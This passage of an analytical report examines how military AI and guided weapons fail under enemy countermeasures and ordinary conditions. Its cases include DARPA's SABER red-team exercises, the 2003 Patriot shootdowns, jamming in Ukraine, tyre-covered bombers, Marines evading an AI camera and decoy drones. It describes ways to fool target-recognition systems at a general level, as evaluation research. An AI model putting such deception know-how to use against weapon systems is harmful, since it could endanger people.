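In a separate passage of the same paper, co-author Ian Goodfellow disagrees about how much ordinary errors matter for security. He argues that the share of inputs that cause errors matters less than whether an attacker can easily find the errors and repeat them. The later Go results support him, since the ring positions are very rare in normal play but an expert can produce them game after game.

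Goodfellow suggests weighing the two kinds of error by how often an attacker will be present. If a defence reduces ordinary accuracy by L points and improves accuracy under attack by G points, it is worth using when

w × G > (1 − w) × L,

where w is the share of uses that involve an attacker. For one published defence, the break-even value of w was 7.1%, which means it gained about 13 points under attack for every point it lost otherwise. An army could use this formula to decide whether a repair for decoys justifies worse performance in fog. It would still have to estimate w, and the enemy may attack less often once the repair is in place.

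### Testing attacks on military AI in the field

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried to replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) worked on defences for machine learning, and its newer SABER programme focuses on attacks. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations of such attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings.

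*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a DARPA call for proposals, treats the results of laboratory attacks as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve in practice. For example, a printed pattern that fools a camera indoors may fail outdoors because of glare, weather or the angle of view.

SABER's plan consists of two exercises with autonomous systems intended for military use. In the first, a red team tries to slow down a ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail more of their missions, such as reconnaissance or strikes. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments. The red team uses only existing methods in the first experiment, which provides a baseline for the new tools it uses in the other three.

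DARPA scores the red team on performance, cost and time, so an attack that takes months to prepare should rate lower than an equally effective one that takes an hour. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the agency will also measure the computing used and compare four levels of access, from full knowledge of the AI model to very little. Comparing access levels could help testers estimate how much less dangerous an enemy is if it has never captured the weapon.

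The exercises do not cover everything an enemy might do. The red team may break into a computer to alter the AI or its sensor data, but it may not take over a vehicle's steering directly. This keeps the experiment focused on AI, although a real enemy would use whichever method was easiest. In remarks published by DARPA, Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, said he also wants to learn how an adversary could combine several kinds of attack, which tests of one method at a time would not reveal.

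The public page for DARPA's SABER programme lists no results and describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown". Outsiders may not see much detail later either, because participants need security clearances for the exercises and DARPA must approve any publication. In Europe, *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting up adversarial testing of military software in 2026 and 2027, followed by an open robustness benchmark by 2029.

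### Access, time and control outside the experiments

The Go attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked, and the winner of each game was always clear. An enemy could do the same with a munition only after capturing one and getting its software to run on other computers. Without a copy, the enemy would have to learn from real attacks on its own forces, and it might not know whether a munition missed because of the decoys or because of a broken fin.

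KataGo was also not updated while the attacker trained. An army can update its munitions, and an update may stop an attack from working even if nobody knows about the weakness. Wang and colleagues saw some sign of this when an attacker that had trained against a very early version of KataGo did poorly against later ones. But the ring weakness remained after years of updates and several deliberate attempts to repair it, so an army cannot count on routine updates to remove a flaw.

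The largest difference is perhaps how much control the attacker has over conditions. In Go, players can place stones exactly where they intend, and both sides see the whole board. An enemy arranging decoys has to cope with wind, changing light and a munition that may approach from any direction. If region B required each decoy to be within a few centimetres of the right spot, an enemy who knew about the region could still seldom create those conditions.

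KataGo's losses don't provide an estimate of the inducement rate, because the attacker's 97% win rate is its chance of success once it knows the weakness and is playing. The inducement rate also depends on how likely a real enemy is to learn of a weakness and how often it would then use it. Estimating these requires other evidence, such as how enemies have behaved after studying captured weapons.

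## Failures seen in war and military exercises

Researchers who attack a Go program or a drone decide how much the attacker knows and how long it may train. Nobody sets such limits in war, so war records give testers some idea of which weaknesses real enemies find. The records also give some idea of how often weapons fail without an enemy's help. The best documented failures that no enemy caused happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American forces twice shot down friendly aircraft.

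### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky and its software classifies them. In automatic mode, it fires at threats unless an operator stops it. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped all of them. They also fired on two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members.

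The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes several ordinary conditions that coincided:

- Patriot's software used very broad criteria to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, because the criteria had to cover many types from around the world. The Tornado met them as it began its descent.
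- The Tornado's identification equipment, which answers coded radio signals to show that an aircraft is friendly, had a fault. Its power supply had probably failed without setting off a warning in the cockpit.
- The Patriot battery had not loaded a simpler code that all coalition aircraft also used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other air traffic.
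- The crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Iraq caused none of these conditions, although the crew hurried because of the threat of Iraqi missiles.

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before Patriot fired. The F/A-18 was shot down under this new procedure. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

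### Whether tests from a profile would have met these conditions

FlightGlobal reported that the Ministry of Defence called the circumstances of the Tornado's loss "unique". The Defense Science Board was less surprised, because the identification equipment had already performed poorly in many training exercises. The circumstances could still have been unique, since common faults may combine in a rare way.

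Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that some of the same kinds of incident had occurred in operational tests before the war. They still occurred in tests of later software, especially when events departed from the script. The Army therefore had some evidence of the problem but did not act on it. Frankl and colleagues' model assumes that every failure testers see leads to a repair, which did not happen here.

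Reproducing a shootdown would have taken far more tests. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,500. Testers drawing sorties from an accurate profile would need about 61,500 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one shootdown. No live exercise includes nearly that many, but a simulator running a million missions a day would finish them in an hour and a half.

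The usual stopping rule would also have been too lenient. A system this reliable has an 86% chance of completing 3,000 sorties without a shootdown, and that result would support a claim of fewer than 1 shootdown per 1,000 sorties. Over 41,000 sorties, that limit would allow 41 shootdowns.

A simulator would also have needed to include equipment faults that gave no warning, codes that nobody had loaded and interference between radars. A modeller who treated these as unrelated might have underestimated how likely they were to occur together. The British investigators thought, for example, that the missing communications equipment might help explain the missing codes.

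The number of friendly aircraft was probably the most important factor in Patriot's friendly-fire incidents in Iraq. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles, and the Defense Science Board considered largely automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. At the same rate of mistakes per friendly sortie, a war with 1,000 enemy missiles and only 1,000 friendly sorties would have had about a 5% chance of even one such mistake. A competent simulation of that war could have led testers to conclude that the risk to friendly aircraft hardly mattered.

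The Army's training had the same gap. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that an Army briefing attributed a decline in officers' ability to keep track of other aircraft to 12 years of concentrating mainly on ballistic missiles. The Army therefore does not seem to have trained or tested with a good profile, which would have included the conditions behind both shootdowns.

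Friendly fire remains a normal hazard of air war. In *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, Toropin (2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026, that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es in March, and that a US cruiser shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024. Investigators are still examining the F-16's loss, and these facts alone do not show how much automation contributed to any of the three incidents.

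### Guided weapons under jamming in Ukraine

Iraq hardly interfered with the coalition's electronics. Russia has interfered with Ukraine's on a huge scale, mostly by jamming the satellite signals that many Western weapons use to navigate. In May 2024 The Washington Post published figures from confidential Ukrainian assessments:

| Weapon | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur artillery shell | More than 50% hit their targets in early 2023 | Below 10% within months |
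| JDAM guided bomb | Introduced in February 2023, with success rates falling within weeks | Improved guidance in May, a new low in July, and above 60% for much of the year |
| GBU-39 small bomb | Nearly 90% hit after deliveries began in November 2023 | No fall reported by spring 2024 |

The figures for Excalibur are approximate. Ukrainian troops fired far fewer shells later in the period and did not observe where many of them landed. The officials who discussed the assessments also wanted to draw attention to the problem.

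In *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, Patt (2024) told the US Congress of a steeper drop, with Excalibur's success rate falling from 70% to 6% in six weeks. He credited the figures to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. If the initial 30% miss rate had ordinary causes that did not change, jamming added 64 percentage points and caused roughly two-thirds of the later misses. Jamming may also have caused some of the early misses, which would raise its share.

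Jamming was far more predictable than the decoy arrangement in region B. Russia had invested in it for years, and a US official told the Post that the Pentagon had expected jamming to defeat some guided weapons. But Western forces had never used these weapons against an opponent with Russia's ability to jam them, so a profile based on past wars would have contained little heavy jamming, far less than one based on intelligence about Russia. Because the tactic was already known, a tester only needed to try the shell under enough jamming.

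### Tyres on bombers and Marines in a cardboard box

A weapon can navigate despite satellite jamming if its seeker compares the scene below with stored images, but the enemy can change the scene. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* shows a Russian bomber at Engels air base with tyres on its wings in August 2023, after repeated Ukrainian drone attacks. By October 2024, DroneXL (2024) had reported up to 20 tyres per wing at a second base, inside the Arctic Circle.

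Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. That is good evidence of a weakness in such models, but it does not show that any missile missed a bomber because of the tyres. An earlier article in The War Zone said it was unknown how well the tactic worked, and some observers thought the tyres might be meant to physically protect the planes.

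The Task & Purpose article *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises a DARPA exercise that Paul Scharre recounts in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers trained a system to detect people by having US Marines walk around in front of it for six days. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a fir tree he had stripped.

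Eight attempts are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Even if they were independent, the system might detect up to about 31% of such attempts, at 95% confidence. Scharre also warns that the exercise does not show what detection systems could do by 2023, let alone now. The exercise is more useful as an example of how quickly people can find a weakness without reading any code, although these Marines had the unusual advantage of a week beside the machine.

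| Countermeasure | What the opponent controlled | Cost | Time | How likely the conditions were beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite jamming | Radio signals over the battlefield | Years of investment in jammers | Weeks to months for each weapon | Rare in earlier wars but expected from Russia |
| Tyres | The look of its own parked aircraft | Up to 40 tyres for the wings of one bomber | Unknown | Practically zero |
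| Marines' disguises | How the Marines moved and what covered them | A box or a small tree | One day, after six days with the system | Very rare, and absent from the training data |

Tyres would easily have counted as a "practicable" countermeasure under the US directive, but a tester in 2022 would have found it hard to think of them.

### A weapon that chose its own target

A Russian Molniya drone that exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 comes much closer to being plainly autonomous than the weapons in these cases. It killed three people, the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has attributed to a drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had selected its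 target itself, according to the introduction to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian interview about drone autonomy.

This strike is difficult to classify. If the software mistook the petrol station for a military target, it failed in an ordinary street with no enemy deception, much as the munition does in region A. If the makers wanted it to attack petrol stations, the software worked as intended and the makers are at fault.

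The wreckage is better evidence of what an enemy can learn. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that investigators found the drone's object-recognition software unencrypted and readable. Readable code doesn't give an enemy a working copy, but it removes one of the main obstacles to making one. In the munition example, an enemy running a copy could find region B far sooner than by testing decoys in the field.

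Ukraine also used a simpler defense, interceptor drones. They first shot down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June, according to *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (sUAS News, 2026), a trade article that highlights one maker's interceptors. On 3 July, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that the drones were already in mass use. An interceptor can destroy a drone without relying on a flaw in its recognition software, so a weapon can suffer heavy losses while its worst software weaknesses remain unexploited.

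### How quickly each side adapts

Published figures on the speed of adaptation vary widely, even when they come from the same person:

| Change | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Excalibur loses most of its accuracy | Six weeks in Patt's written testimony, "a few months" in his remarks to Defense One (2024) |
| A Ukrainian radio needs reprogramming or replacement | About three months in the testimony, about three weeks in the remarks |
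| A new weapon passes its peak effectiveness | About two weeks, in the testimony |
| JDAM receives improved guidance | About three months after its introduction, according to The Washington Post |
| Russian jamming pushes JDAM to a new low | About two months after that improvement |

The figures for radios differ by a factor of four, so no test schedule should depend on just one of them. All the figures are still short compared with the length of a weapons programme. Even the 75-day simulation of decoy arrangements on a 10-metre grid would take longer than the six weeks in which Excalibur's performance reportedly collapsed.

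Fixing failures quickly seems to help. Patt told Congress that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones achieve about 50% efficiency, while units that depend on companies struggle to reach 20%. The units with programmers may also have better pilots or equipment, so programming may not explain the whole gap. Moore pointed out the limit of this approach. An army might spend six months teaching a model to recognise aircraft covered with tyres, and the next day the enemy could cover them with something else.

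The result of a successful red-team exercise on an autonomous weapon needs an expiry date. Even if the team put in many times the enemy's effort, the result applies only to the access and methods that the testers assumed when they stopped.

### Why the cases do not give a ratio

In Iraq, Patriot had two known disasters from ordinary conditions, and no Iraqi missile clearly defeated it. In Ukraine, jamming may have caused most of Excalibur's misses. Much of this difference comes from the opponents, so an average share of failures caused by enemy action would not describe either war accurately.

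The public record is also a poor sample of failures. The deaths of allied pilots lead to formal inquiries, and some of the findings become public. However, the Defense Science Board often lacked the data to identify the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents, and its full report is classified. An army that has discovered how to fool an enemy weapon has good reason to keep the method secret, and the weapon's owner may not want to admit the failure.

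Troops can also distort the figures by giving up on a weapon that stops working. Suppose they fire 900 shells while the hit rate is 50%, then only 100 more after it drops to 10%. The average over all 1,000 shells is 46%, far above the current rate. Ukrainian gunners largely abandoned Excalibur, so a profile based only on how often they fired it would give too little weight to the conditions in which it failed.

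Most of the weapons in these cases were not autonomous. An Excalibur shell flies to coordinates that a person has chosen, and a Patriot crew decided to fire at the Tornado. Jamming a satellite receiver also differs from deceiving software that selects targets. The cases are therefore better evidence of how enemies behave than of how often an autonomous weapon would fail.

### How a countermeasure enters the operational profile

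Tricks that work tend to spread, and testers can count the common ones in records of their use. Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed foam or wooden drones alongside its armed ones, each fitted with a lens that gives it a similar radar signature. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that these decoys made up half of the drones in Russian attacks. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. If testers sampled drones from those attacks to build test scenarios, about half would be decoys, so the testers would not need to search for this trick specifically.

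The same would happen with region B. Before the enemy knows about the decoy arrangement, testers need 30 million runs drawn from the profile for a 95% chance of finding it. If the enemy then starts using it in 20% of missions and the army updates the profile, 14 runs are enough. The army can now measure the inducement rate as an ordinary frequency, and B comes first in both rankings of failures.

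Even an out-of-date profile would work. If the army averages over the past year and the enemy has used the decoys only in the last month, the decoys appear in about 1.7% of the scenarios, and about 180 runs would probably reveal the problem. But an army that flies 100 missions a month would already have lost 20 munitions to the decoys, or hit 20 wrong targets, before the first month's records were complete.

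After developers fix the weakness, the enemy may stop using the decoys. If testers then drop the decoy arrangement from the profile, a later software update could bring the weakness back without anyone noticing. It is safer to keep old countermeasures in a permanent set of tests, as some drone researchers do with old opponents.

Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, offers the hypothesis that a false signature may work at first but fail once engineers have trained the system on confirmed examples. If he is right, a decoy is most effective before the profile includes it. Testers can now put tyres on simulated bombers as often as satellite pictures suggest, but they cannot use those pictures to estimate the frequency of a covering that Russia has not yet tried.
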